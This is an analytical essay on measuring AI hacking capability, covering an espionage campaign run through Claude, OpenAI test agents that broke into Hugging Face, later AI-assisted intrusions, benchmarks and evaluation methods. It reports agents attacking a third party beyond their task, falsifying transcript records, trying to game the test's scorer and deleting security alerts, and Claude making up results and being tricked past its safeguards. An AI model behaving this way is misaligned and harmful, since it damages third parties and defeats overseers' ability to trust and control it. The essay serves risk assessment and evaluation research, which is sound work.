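Claude mapped the networks, found flaws, wrote exploits, tried stolen passwords on other systems and sorted the stolen data by its value to a spy. People made decisions at three main points:

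- whether to go from studying a target to attacking it
- whether to use stolen passwords to move further into the network
- which data to take and keep

Anthropic doesn't report how often the operators rejected or changed a proposal. If they approved everything, their approvals added little, since a program could have done the same, but if they rejected half, their judgement may have mattered a great deal.

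It is also unclear how much of the planning Claude did. The report describes Claude both as the system that broke attacks into tasks and as an "execution engine" inside a larger automated system whose own logic managed the phases. If Claude wrote the plan, that would be evidence of the model's ability, but a fixed sequence built into the larger system would be closer to the expert's plan that Mamun and colleagues gave their agents.

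Claude often overstated its results and sometimes made them up. It claimed to have passwords that didn't work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. The framework checked exploits automatically by making the target send back a signal if the attack had worked. No such simple check exists for whether a document is secret or valuable, so the operators had to verify the claims themselves. Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

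### 80 to 90% of what?

Anthropic estimates that the AI carried out 80 to 90% of the "tactical work" on its own. Its report also puts the human share at 10 to 20% of "total effort", which is a different quantity because choosing a target takes effort but isn't tactical work. Other accounts changed what the percentage referred to. The law firm Paul, Weiss wrote that Claude executed 80 to 90% "of the operation", and SecureWorld's *Anthropic: China-Linked Hackers Used AI to Automate Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025) gave the same range as a share "of the intrusion lifecycle".

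Anthropic says it analysed the pace of the operation, the number of requests and patterns of activity, but it gives no formula. Two examples in its report show how much the unit matters. In one, Claude spent 1 to 4 hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing and approving the work. In the other, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours extracting a database, and a person spent 5 to 20 minutes.

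| Unit | Claude's share in the two examples |
|---|---|
| Working time | 86% to 99% |
| Listed steps | 85% (23 of 27) |
| Listed approvals | 0% (0 of 2) |

Claude's share of the steps falls within Anthropic's estimate, but probably by coincidence. Splitting "maps attack surface" into ten smaller steps would raise that share without changing the attack.

The working time also leaves out the time it took to build the framework. Suppose Claude works for 10 hours on each of 30 targets and a person spends half an hour on each. Claude's share is 95%. If the operators also spent 200 hours building the framework, counting that time would lower Claude's share to 58%.

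How much of the campaign's success to credit to the model depends on what the group could have done without it, so even knowing the model's exact share of the work wouldn't be enough to tell. A well-resourced state-sponsored group could presumably have broken into some of these organisations with an older model or without any AI. Anthropic compares the campaign only with one it had reported a few months earlier, in which people directed the work much more closely. The operators, targets and framework may all have differed, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the model.

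Outsiders can't check the estimate either. The report names no victims and omits the logs and any technical traces that other organisations could look for in their own records. Anthropic could see only what the group did with Claude, so any work done by hand or with other models is missing. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in how capable Claude appears, and it argues in the report that the same abilities make Claude crucial for defence. But it also admits that Claude invented results and that the group got past Claude's safeguards with a simple false story, which makes the report more credible. I think the report is good evidence that Claude did most of the hands-on work, but weak evidence for any particular percentage.

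### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 OpenAI was using ExploitGym to measure the hacking ability of two models. People had supplied the tasks, tools and computing power, and switched off the usual safety filters. Tens of thousands of agents took part. Under their instructions, exploiting anything other than the specified flaw would count as a failure, and nobody told any of them to attack Hugging Face.

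OpenAI let outside researchers examine the records. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report on six days of work at OpenAI's offices for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. They traced how Hugging Face became the target:

- **8 July:** an agent that had judged its task impossible left a request for help where other agents could read it. Others answered, and about 1,200 agents eventually exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.
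- **9 July:** the same agent noticed a restricted dataset on Hugging Face with records from a similar hacking test, and asked whether any other agent had a login.
- **10 July:** another agent found working logins that were exposed on the internet and shared them.
- **11 July:** that agent found a flaw in Hugging Face's service. Once a different agent had reproduced the result, hundreds dropped their other projects to join in, and by the afternoon they were running code on Hugging Face's servers.
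- **12 July:** most of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped early in the morning for reasons that remain unclear.
- **13 July:** Hugging Face locked out the rest.

About 700 agents took part in the attack. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained administrator-level access to parts of its infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had tampered with its public models or datasets.

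The agents also managed the operation. Some handed out tasks, others specialised, and they tested each other's discoveries. One coordinator sent about 10% of all the assignments while it was active, although its projects were mostly about deceiving the test's scorer. Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have, even with a very long run. The intrusion is therefore evidence of what hundreds of cooperating agents with large budgets can do, and a single agent might have achieved much less.

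Accounts of the agents' motive differ. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's inference that the whole intrusion was an attempt to cheat on the test, because the agents thought the company might host the test's solutions. OpenAI also describes an attempt to steal solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who had the agents' messages and written reasoning, found that the main aim was to learn how the scorer worked. Many agents were already confident that their tasks had no solution.

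The agents probably did not need the attack even to cheat. They had worked out how to produce the flags, but they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify them. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have submitted the flags and received full marks.

### What people contributed to it

Although nobody chose Hugging Face as a target, the test itself pushed agents towards cheating. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any model, and OpenAI found that these unsolved tasks made up 93% of those the agents discussed with each other. Agents were also more likely to join the discussions when they had more tokens for reasoning.

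The choice of model mattered too. About 95% of the agents involved ran the research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, and about 5% ran GPT-5.6 Sol. These percentages don't show how much more likely the research model was to attack, because they also depend on how many agents ran each model in total.

OpenAI's later experiments suggest that the scaffold had a very large effect on how readily the agents attacked systems outside the task. The agents had originally run with a lightweight, general prompt. When OpenAI repeated the test with the scaffold and prompt from its Codex product, the tendency to attack those systems fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. The result is preliminary and comes from the company whose products it favours. The test also measured the model's tendency to attack, so it doesn't show that the Codex scaffold made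 the model any less able to do so.

People also had chances to stop the agents. On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity, and staff traced it to an ExploitGym test whose agents were communicating through a shared service. The staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. OpenAI took the service offline on 5 July, after agents had overloaded it and taken control of it. The company made some repairs and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. According to its report, the incident-response leaders had not understood why the agents' communication mattered.

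A person's share of the technical work is a poor guide to their legal or moral responsibility. A GTG-1002 operator who approved a theft in five minutes did almost none of the work, but chose to steal. At OpenAI nobody chose to attack Hugging Face, but people decided to run the test, switch off the filters and continue after the first alert. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on. Whether that amounts to negligence depends on what staff knew and could reasonably have foreseen, not on how many commands the agents ran.

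The evidence here is much stronger than for GTG-1002. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, OpenAI published its own account, and outside researchers had about 1,300 transcripts. But the transcripts have weaknesses:

- At least 96 contain falsified results, because agents had found a way to make the record show a different command from the one they ran. Those that Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests, but they can't rule out subtler ones.
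- The records cover a little over 90% of the agents' activity on their message board.
- The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. It made mistakes, and it was also one of the two models under investigation.

These problems affect the details more than the main conclusion. OpenAI, which had the most to lose from that conclusion, agrees that its agents carried out the attack without instructions to do so.

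The case is less impressive as a display of new hacking techniques. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that the attacker's speed and autonomy were new, and that the agents relied mainly on exposed service credentials once they could run code. But the agents also found previously unknown flaws, so the attack didn't rely only on exposed credentials.

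### Attacks reported in late 2026

In three campaigns reported in November 2026, investigators found direct evidence of an AI agent at work. All three had human operators.

The largest of these attacks used an open-source framework called ARTEX. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) reports the security firm CrowdStrike's findings on a China-linked group it calls Vapor Panda. The group attacked more than 200 organisations in the 11 days from 17 October, and CrowdStrike confirmed that the group was active inside nine of them. The framework ran mostly on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Some agents planned the work and others carried it out. In one intrusion, the planning agents read about 1.4 billion tokens, 14 times the budget AISI allowed for its longest runs on "The Last Ones".

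Transcripts that CrowdStrike recovered show the operator giving instructions at decision points. In an attack on a Greek government body, the operator also gave the agent a file from 2022 with keys to the organisation's mail server, and another key that reportedly came from a 2024 leak. The agent used them to read emails and reach the internal network. Counting commands would attribute nearly all of this intrusion to the agent, although it might not have got in without the keys.

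This was the first time CrowdStrike had seen Vapor Panda use AI, and the group's list of targets grew at the same time. The agents probably helped it attack more organisations at once. But the group may also have gained staff or received new orders, so we can't attribute all of the growth to AI.

Help Net Security also describes a smaller campaign that Kaspersky, another security firm, investigated at educational institutions in Africa and Latin America. The attackers broke in by hand, explored for about a day and then did nothing for two weeks. They then installed a program controlled by an AI agent, and within three to four days they had taken over the network's administrator accounts. The model ran on the attackers' server and the program on the victim's computer only carried out commands, so a victim who examined just that program would have found no AI in it.

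Antoniuk (2026) describes the third campaign in *Kazakhstan-linked hackers used AI agent to spy on Central Asian governments*. The security firm CloudSEK discovered it after a group known as Silent Lynx left a server exposed. The server held stolen government documents, hacking tools and records of an attacker working with Hermes, an open-source agent that mostly used DeepSeek's models. The operator sent the agent instructions in Russian, sometimes from a phone. The agent helped explore networks, collect data and erase traces, and it could run some destructive commands without asking for approval. The records are strong evidence that the group used AI, but they don't show how much of the operation the AI carried out.

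In December 2026 the New York Times reported that US officials suspected China-linked hackers of using the ARTEX framework to break into systems connected to the FBI and other agencies. China denies involvement. Gulf News' *US agency breaches raise alarm* notes that the FBI had issued an alert about ARTEX the month before without publicly connecting it to those breaches. Researchers had found more than 1,600 exposed ARTEX control panels by early November, so the framework was clearly available, but that doesn't establish who used it against a particular agency. The table therefore leaves these breaches out. Its last column rates the evidence for who did what, which can be weak even when the attack certainly happened.

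| Case | Target choice | Planning | Execution | Verification | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | Operators | Claude and the framework, with human approval at key points | Mostly Claude, using ordinary tools | Automatic checks for exploits, people for other claims | Moderate: one provider's unpublished logs |
| Hugging Face | Agents | Agents | Agents | Agents, by reproducing each other's results | Strong: transcripts, the victim's records and OpenAI's own account |
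| Vapor Panda | Operators | Agents, with instructions from the operator | Mostly agents, sometimes with keys the operator supplied | Unclear | Fairly strong: recovered transcripts |
| Educational institutions | Operators | People until the break-in, then mostly the model | People broke in, the agent did most of the rest | Unclear | Moderate: one security firm's investigation |
| Silent Lynx | Probably the operator | Unclear | Shared between the operator and the agent | Unclear | Strong for the use of AI, weak for its share |

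## When is a measured capability a meaningful means of attack?

A measured capability matters for security if it lets an attacker do something they couldn't do, or couldn't afford, with the tools, people and other models already available. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol found and exploited unreported flaws in mobile phones and a widely used database system. But GPT-5.5 had also found the most severe of these flaws, so anyone who already had GPT-5.5 would have gained little from Sol's discoveries. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra later exploited several zero-days that Sol had missed, which is better evidence that a new model gave attackers a capability they lacked.

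### A novice, a criminal group and a state

The answer depends on the attacker, as three examples with invented figures show.

Suppose a novice with $100 trying to break into a small company's network would succeed 2% of the time with downloaded tools and online tutorials, 15% with a free agent that runs an older model, and 40% with a new model. The new model adds 25 percentage points, not the 38 it would add if the novice had no other AI, because the novice could have used the older model. If the new model's safety filters block nine attempts in ten, the success rate with it falls to 4%, and the novice would do better with the older model. RAND's trial compared novices who had AI with novices who had none, so it measured the kind of difference that is 38 points in this example.

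A criminal group can hire people who already have the skills, so it cares more about whether an attack pays. If an attempt succeeds with probability *p*, brings in *V* and costs *c*, the group makes money on average when

$$pV > c$$

The smallest payment worth pursuing is therefore *c*/*p*. A hired team that costs $5,000 per attempt and succeeds 10% of the time can profit only from victims who would pay more than $50,000. An agent that costs $500 per attempt and succeeds 5% of the time can profit from anyone who would pay more than $10,000. The agent succeeds half as often as the team, but it makes many smaller companies worth attacking.

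A state can employ specialists for months, and Irregular estimates that an experienced person would typically need several days to find and exploit the database flaw Sol found. The state would therefore mainly gain speed and scale from using a model. Suppose 20 specialists each attack one network a week and succeed half the time, for ten successes and ten failures. If each specialist instead supervises ten agents that each attack one network a week and succeed 10% of the time, the state gets 20 successes but 180 failures. Any of those failures could alert a victim, so a state that needs secrecy might prefer to have its specialists carry out the attacks themselves.

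The alternatives also improve over time. Digital Watch reports AISI's view that recent gains in hacking ability aren't limited to one family of models. In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* treated all three new models, including the cheapest, as "High" in cybersecurity, five months after OpenAI first used that level. Each developer can therefore argue that its model adds little to what its rivals already offer. If they all rely on that argument, none of them will restrict access. Policymakers would do better to compare each model with what attackers would still have if every leading developer restricted access, which would include open-weight models, ordinary hacking tools and hired experts.

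### Capability is one part of risk

Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, argue that a benchmark covers only part of what a risk assessment needs. A full assessment identifies a way to cause harm and estimates how often people will use it and how much damage it will do. Attackers are more likely to adopt a technique if it cuts costs, reaches more victims at once, takes little skill or gets past existing defences. The damage depends on who adopts the technique, whether it makes new kinds of attack possible and how many more people can carry out attacks because of it.

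Language models are good at writing phishing messages, which trick people into giving away passwords or money, but the FBI's complaint centre saw no notable increase in reported phishing from 2022 to 2023. Another monitoring group recorded a sudden drop in phishing in March 2023 and attributed it to the closure of a service that gave away domain names. If that explanation is right, attackers were short of domain names rather than well-written emails, so a model that wrote better emails didn't help them much.

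Lukošiūtė and Swanda also wrote 100 requests of the kind an attacker might send to a chat assistant. GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro complied with at least 90% of them and answered between 33% and 55% correctly. Lukošiūtė and Swanda still judged the risk to be moderate, because the assistants sped up known techniques mostly for people who already had some skill, and didn't greatly reduce costs or let one attacker reach many more victims.

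This judgement about chat assistants has held up fairly well. In RAND's trial, newer chatbots gave novices little help with the harder challenges. But Lukošiūtė and Swanda also wrote that agents often required custom scaffolds and "immense skill to build", and that attackers might adopt agents more widely if this changed. It has since changed, and RAND's researchers later solved the same challenges with Claude Code and simple prompts, while Vapor Panda ran its large campaign on an open-source framework.

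Results since early 2025 therefore greatly weaken the paper's evidence that attackers were slow to adopt AI, but not its framework. The paper had identified all three factors that changed: cost, scale and accessibility. We still know little about the damage. For example, nobody has shown how many of Vapor Panda's intrusions would have succeeded without AI.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda also consider the objection that nobody can predict which abilities will become dangerous, so testers should measure many of them as an early warning. They reply that researchers have limited time and must set priorities. I think the objection has become stronger, because models have improved so quickly that waiting for evidence of widespread use could leave defenders with little time to respond.

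They also ask evaluators to report costs and to compare models with existing tools. Stanford CRFM's *BountyBench* (2025) follows the first suggestion. It tests agents on 25 software systems whose owners pay rewards for reported flaws, and puts a dollar value on the agents' attacks and repairs. The rewards are at best a rough guide to what a criminal would earn, because they reflect what a flaw is worth to the owner.

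### From a test to a defended target

Because "The Last Ones" had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, AISI said it could not tell whether Mythos Preview would be able to attack well-defended systems.

A small chance of detection at each step can greatly reduce the chance of completing a long attack. Suppose each of the 32 steps has a 5% chance of alerting a defender who then ends the attack. Only 19% of attempts would get through all the steps undetected. If detection were unrelated to the model's other failures, Mythos Preview's completion rate would fall from 30% to about 6%, or to about 22% with a 1% chance of detection per step. These detection rates are only illustrative, but they show why a completion rate on an undefended range can't be applied directly to a defended one.

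The model also started inside the network. An outside attacker would first have to get in, perhaps with a stolen password or through an unpatched flaw. Getting in is less of an obstacle for a criminal group that can buy stolen passwords than for a novice who doesn't know where to find them.

Many tests of exploit development switch off some protections. ExploitGym's main test did, and GPT-5.5 lost most of its V8 exploits once the standard defences were on. Irregular likewise disabled a browser's content sandbox in a test where Astra exploited a new flaw. Under ordinary settings, Astra would have needed a second exploit to escape the sandbox.

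Testers also often choose targets they know contain a usable flaw. An agent that knows a solution exists has good reason to keep trying, while a real attacker has to decide when to give up. Most large programs probably contain some flaw, but the attacker may not be able to reach it or use it for their goal.

Tests that include defences have given mixed results. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (February 2026) describes a scenario called "EDR Evasion", named after software that watches computers for signs of attack. The agent had to learn the network's detection rules and avoid them, and setting off too many alarms at once locked it out for a while. GPT-5.3-Codex initially got around this by using an exposed key it found to reach the alert system and delete the alerts. OpenAI considered the key a mistake in the test and removed it, and the model then failed. Real networks contain mistakes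 like this too, so the first result is still informative.

AISI planned to build ranges with active monitoring and real-time responses to attacks. The Astra models later succeeded on "Zero Energy", an AISI range that is better protected than "The Last Ones". Although a router fault helped the models at the start, this success is much stronger evidence about protected networks than results on "The Last Ones".

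A test can also be harder than a real attack. Many small organisations have nobody watching their networks at night, and a criminal who fails against one company can move on to another. A model's failure against a well-defended target is reassuring for the owner of that target, but much less so for a small company with old software.

### CyScenarioBench

Irregular has built two benchmarks intended to close some of these gaps. *CyScenarioBench* describes a private set of long, simulated attacks. The designers study real incidents to work out which decisions the attackers faced and what limited their choices. They turn these into attack trees, diagrams of the possible routes to a goal and the conditions each step requires. They then build new networks around the trees, so an agent can't succeed by remembering a published solution.

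The networks include monitoring tools that respond to the agent's actions and simulated employees, some easier to deceive than others. Some scenarios require the agent to extract a password from a recorded meeting. Irregular distinguishes three levels of testing: a single task, a sequence of steps along one route, and a whole campaign with several possible routes. A model may do each task well and still fail the campaign because it loses track of which computers it controls or can't recover from its mistakes.

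Irregular acknowledges that simulated defences and employees can't fully reproduce real ones. The benchmark also doesn't comprehensively test groups of cooperating agents, which is an important omission after the Hugging Face intrusion.

### FrontierCyber

Irregular's *FrontierCyber* uses real phones, databases, web services and other systems instead of simulated ones. Nobody plants a flaw or tells the agent where to look. Each challenge fixes three things:

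- **Environment:** the system under attack, including its version and settings.
- **Objective:** the result the agent must achieve, such as reading a protected file.
- **Configuration:** the agent's starting access, tools, information and budget.

A hidden string or similar marker proves that an agent succeeded, and other markers reveal partial progress. For example, Irregular installs an app with a unique name on a phone. If an agent that should have access only to the browser mentions that name, it has probably got past the browser's limits, even if it never reaches the objective.

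The targets change as their makers release updates and as flaws become public. Irregular therefore compares models only if they were tested at the same time and on the same version of the benchmark, which it calls a snapshot.

This table combines results from several of Irregular's evaluations. The first three rows come from shorter tasks that each test one kind of skill. GPT-5.6 Sol appears twice because Irregular's report on Astra gives new results for it.

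| Test | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol, first report | GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra report | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking networks | 86% | 100% | 98% | 94% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting flaws | 72% | 92% | 91% | 85% | 100% |
| Evading detection | 53% | 54% | 56% | 51% | 52% |
| CyScenarioBench, average success | 0% | – | 28% | 27% | 59% |
| FrontierCyber, challenges solved | – | – | 19 of 197 | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |

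GPT-5.3-Codex solved no scenarios on CyScenarioBench, while Astra solved 9 of 10 at least once. But the models barely differ in evading detection. Astra solved 20 of the 22 short tasks at least once and never failed in the other two categories, so the two it never solved must have been about evasion. The set of tasks may have changed between reports, which makes small differences unreliable, but evasion shows no sign of the improvement seen elsewhere. This is a good reason not to treat a higher overall score as proof that a model can attack a closely watched network.

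Sol's success rate on FrontierCyber rose from 10% to 15% between the two reports, but the set of challenges had changed, so the rise doesn't show that Sol had improved. Irregular's first report used the best-performing scaffold for each result and left out the cyber safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products, so it is evidence of what a well-equipped attacker could do with Sol if those safeguards were absent.

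Irregular predicts how difficult each challenge will be before any model attempts it. The predictions don't seem very accurate yet:

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Sol did slightly better on "Hard" challenges than on "Easy" ones, and Astra did better on "Hard" than on "Medium". The gap between the models is still convincing because both attempted the same challenges. The top level contained only seven challenges, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, so the failures there are less informative.

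### How developers define dangerous capability

AI companies use thresholds to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes an emerging consensus on these thresholds among the forum's members, which include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It refers to "models or systems" reaching a threshold, but the companies' own definitions mostly describe the model.

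The table includes the 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's and Anthropic's policies. In its version, Anthropic listed hacking as an ability to investigate but set no formal threshold that would trigger particular safeguards.

| Developer and level | What the model can do | Tools around the model | Human help |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Remove existing obstacles to larger attacks, by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets or automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | No mention | No explicit limit |
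| OpenAI, Critical, first condition | Develop working zero-day exploits of all severity levels in many hardened, critical systems | No mention | None |
| OpenAI, Critical, second condition | Plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from beginning to end | No mention | Only a high-level goal |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Help enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | No mention | A human attacker, since the level concerns uplift |
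| Anthropic, 2025 | Greatly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks | No mention | Possible but not necessary |

Google DeepMind's definition is closest to the test of what an attacker gains, because estimating added harm requires considering what would happen otherwise. OpenAI's High level also includes a comparison, since it concerns obstacles that attackers currently face. Its Critical level includes no comparison, so a model could meet it even if criminals already had an equally good model.

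None of the definitions specifies a scaffold or a budget, so testers have to choose both. Their choices can determine whether a model appears to meet a definition.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and the "High" level

OpenAI first treated a model as High in February 2026. In the system card, OpenAI says it had no definitive evidence that the model, GPT-5.3-Codex, had reached that level but couldn't rule it out. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put it more simply in public, calling it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" (Fortune, 2026).

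The decision rested mainly on three tests:

- On professional-level CTF tasks, GPT-5.3-Codex did as well as GPT-5.2-Codex.
- On CVE-Bench, a set of real flaws in web applications, it succeeded 90% of the time, compared with 87% for GPT-5.2-Codex.
- On OpenAI's simulated networks, it solved 12 of 15 scenarios, compared with 8 for GPT-5.2-Codex.

The third result is the best evidence of improvement. In one scenario, earlier models had succeeded only when OpenAI gave them the memory addresses they needed for the exploit, while GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded without them. But a scenario counted as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded. A model with a 5% chance of success per attempt would still solve a scenario 56% of the time, so solving 12 scenarios doesn't show that the model was reliable.

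OpenAI used CVE-Bench to measure consistency, which it says GPT-5.2-Codex lacked. The two models' scores differ by about three runs out of 102, which could easily be due to chance. If the designation depended on consistency on this test, the evidence for designating the two models differently was weak.

OpenAI says that excelling on all three tests is necessary but not sufficient for High, partly because none of the targets had defenders who could interrupt an attack. GPT-5.3-Codex also solved no CyScenarioBench challenges. The precaution still seems reasonable, because waiting for proof would have meant releasing the model with weaker safeguards. But the designation is based on what OpenAI couldn't rule out, so it shouldn't be cited as a measurement of what GPT-5.3-Codex could do.

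### GPT-6 Astra and the "Critical" level

In August 2026 OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, and on 1 September its *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that the model had reached it.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that memory of old flaws may have inflated the score. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different published flaw and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. The results are much better evidence of skill than the perfect score. Astra ran its own code far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, used many fewer tokens and also exploited two zero-days.

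The most relevant evidence for the Critical level comes from tests led by human experts. Astra found new flaws in a hardened browser, escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer. It also combined several new flaws in a hardened operating system to turn an ordinary user's access into full control. Socket reports that this second exploit took less than 12 hours.

These results match part of the first condition, which concerns zero-day exploits. They support the word "many" less well, since they involve one browser and one operating system. *Path to Astra* also doesn't explain what the experts contributed. The exploits would fit the requirement of no human intervention if the experts only chose the targets and checked the results, but the evidence would be weaker if they suggested which component to attack.

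OpenAI's plain-language explanation of the level is looser than its definition. The definition requires the model to work "without human intervention". In the explanation, OpenAI writes that Astra can do the work "with the right tools and access" and "without a person guiding each step". If an expert gave the model two or three hints, its work would not meet the definition but would arguably still fit the explanation.

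Irregular found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, which seems to contradict OpenAI's claim. Different targets, budgets and amounts of expert help could explain the disagreement. "Hardened" can also mean two things. OpenAI's browser and operating system had strong built-in protections, while a hardened company network would also have people or software watching for intruders. Astra's exploits are strong evidence about the first kind of target, but they provide little evidence about whether it could remain undetected on the second.

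A model needs to meet only one of the two conditions, so weak evidence for end-to-end attacks on monitored networks doesn't make the designation wrong. I think the published evidence makes Critical a reasonable judgement, though it doesn't establish every part of the definition.

### Should a threshold apply to the model or the whole system?

The argument for judging the whole system is that the whole system causes the damage. The same model can be almost harmless with one set of filters and dangerous without them, as happened with GPT-5.5 in ExploitGym. OpenAI's results for Astra on the newer V8 flaws came from Daybreak Blue, a restricted form of access for security work, so they don't show what an ordinary customer could do. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* (Patience, 2026) notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each already keep their most cyber-capable configurations behind separate levels of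 access.

A threshold for systems would also cover dangerous combinations of parts that are each modest on their own. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports that success on its hard private tasks rose from near zero in mid-2025 to roughly 60% by late autumn. Irregular attributes the rise to better models, training data and scaffolds together. A company that tracked only improvements in the model could miss part of such a change.

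The case for judging the model is that its developer can control who uses it but can't control every scaffold. Anyone can copy an open-source scaffold and replace the model inside it. A finding that one system is safe could become outdated as soon as somebody published a better scaffold. A thief who copied the model would also be able to run it without the developer's filters. This is why OpenAI's Critical level requires safeguards during development, before any customer has access, and why OpenAI encrypted stored copies of Astra.

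Testers who use a model-based threshold still have to choose a scaffold. A poor scaffold may understate the model's ability, while one that took a team of specialists months to build may overstate what most attackers could do, at least until someone publishes it.

The best compromise is probably to attach the threshold to the model but judge the model by the strongest system that a realistic attacker could soon build around it. The developer can then decide separately which configurations to offer to which users. For instance, it could sell a Critical model to the public with strict filters and give a vetted security firm access with fewer restrictions. Developers of open-weight models can't control access this way, because users can remove the filters and add new scaffolds for as long as copies exist. These developers have to consider what attackers might build years later, and they can't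 withdraw the model if they underestimate this.

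## What should an evaluation vary, fix and report?

Testers need to decide what they want to claim before they choose a scaffold or a budget. To estimate the most an attacker could soon do with a model, they have to build the strongest system their budget allows. If they want to compare two models instead, they should give both the same scaffold, even if one of them would do better in another.

### Matching the test to the claim

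| Claim | Test | What the test can't show |
|---|---|---|
| One model is better at hacking than another | Both models in the same scaffold, with the same tasks, tools and budget | Whether the order would hold in another scaffold, or how well either model could do at its best |
| This is about the most anyone could do with the model | The strongest affordable configuration, without product filters | How much of the result comes from the model, or what an ordinary user could do |
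| Public access would help novices attack | Novices assigned at random to work with or without the ordinary product, filters included | What a skilled attacker could do, or what novices could do if somebody got past the filters |
| The new model caused the improvement | The old and new models in an otherwise identical configuration | Whether the improvement would be as large with other scaffolds, budgets or operators |

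Using a single common scaffold is particularly risky for claims about individual tasks. From pooled data on general agent benchmarks, Hardy and colleagues estimate an 84% probability that task-specific strengths and weaknesses vary more between scaffolds than between models. A claim such as "only this model can exploit this flaw" therefore needs to be tested with several scaffolds, even if one would be enough to show a large difference in average scores.

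An evaluation also needs several kinds of task to support a claim about hacking in general. Hardy and colleagues calculate that spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise the reliability of a ranking of models from about 0.44 to 0.75. If that carries over to security, 100 tasks split among CTFs, exploit development and cyber ranges would be better evidence of general skill than 100 CTF tasks. They also find that absolute scores are less reliable than rankings for every benchmark they studied, which is a problem when checking a model against a fixed threshold.

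For the second claim, one verified success proves that the configuration can do the task, while a failure may only mean that the testers didn't find the right set-up. The result is therefore a lower bound on what the model could do. Irregular reported GPT-5.6 Sol's result with the best scaffold for each task. Testers should be careful with this method, because an attacker who didn't know which scaffold would work would have to pay for runs in all of them to match that score.

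When an evaluation swaps one model for another, prompts that testers wrote for the old model can put the new one at a disadvantage. A reasonable solution is to run both models with the original prompts, then spend equal effort adapting the prompts to each model and run both again. If the new model does better both times, the prompts probably aren't the reason.

### Drawing out ability without giving away the answer

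The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test shows and what the model could do with better elicitation. It can be large, and AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have. AISI's checklist includes a baseline, a pilot study, fixes for glaring failures and a thorough search for better prompts. AISI also warns against data leakage, meaning letting information from the test tasks influence the set-up.

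A procedure along these lines has five steps:

1. Divide the tasks at random into practice tasks and test tasks.
2. Run a simple agent on some practice tasks and repair obvious faults, such as a tool that returns no output.
3. Try different prompts, tools, scaffolds and budgets on the practice tasks only.
4. Fix the best configuration and run it on the test tasks.
5. Report everything from step 3, including the changes that didn't help.

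Without the division in step 1, testers can easily mistake luck for better elicitation. Suppose ten scaffolds are equally good and each solves half of all tasks in the long run. On 40 test tasks with one attempt each, their scores will typically differ from 50% by about 8 percentage points. If the scores vary independently, the best of the ten will average about 62%. Reporting that 62% would overstate the chosen scaffold's ability by 12 points. If testers had chosen the scaffold using practice tasks, its expected score on the test tasks would still be 50%.

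Prompts can also give away part of the solution. "Look closely at the login page" is a hint about one task, whereas "Check whether your exploit worked before you finish" is general advice that would help with tasks the tester has never seen. A tester who has read the solutions may give hints without noticing, so somebody who hasn't read them should write the prompts. Testers should record any remaining hints in the log of human help.

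Elicitation has no natural end, so testers need a rule for stopping. They might stop once three serious changes in a row have failed to raise the practice score by more than the difference between identical reruns. If the score is still rising when the money runs out, they should report that, along with the hours and tokens they used. The right amount of effort also depends on which attacker the evaluation is meant to represent. AISI uses elicitation experiments to represent attackers with different skills and resources. A novice would probably give up long before a team of specialists, so an evaluation could report one score after a day of elicitation and another after a month.

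### When does failure justify "cannot do"?

If an agent fails all *n* independent attempts at a task, the highest success rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

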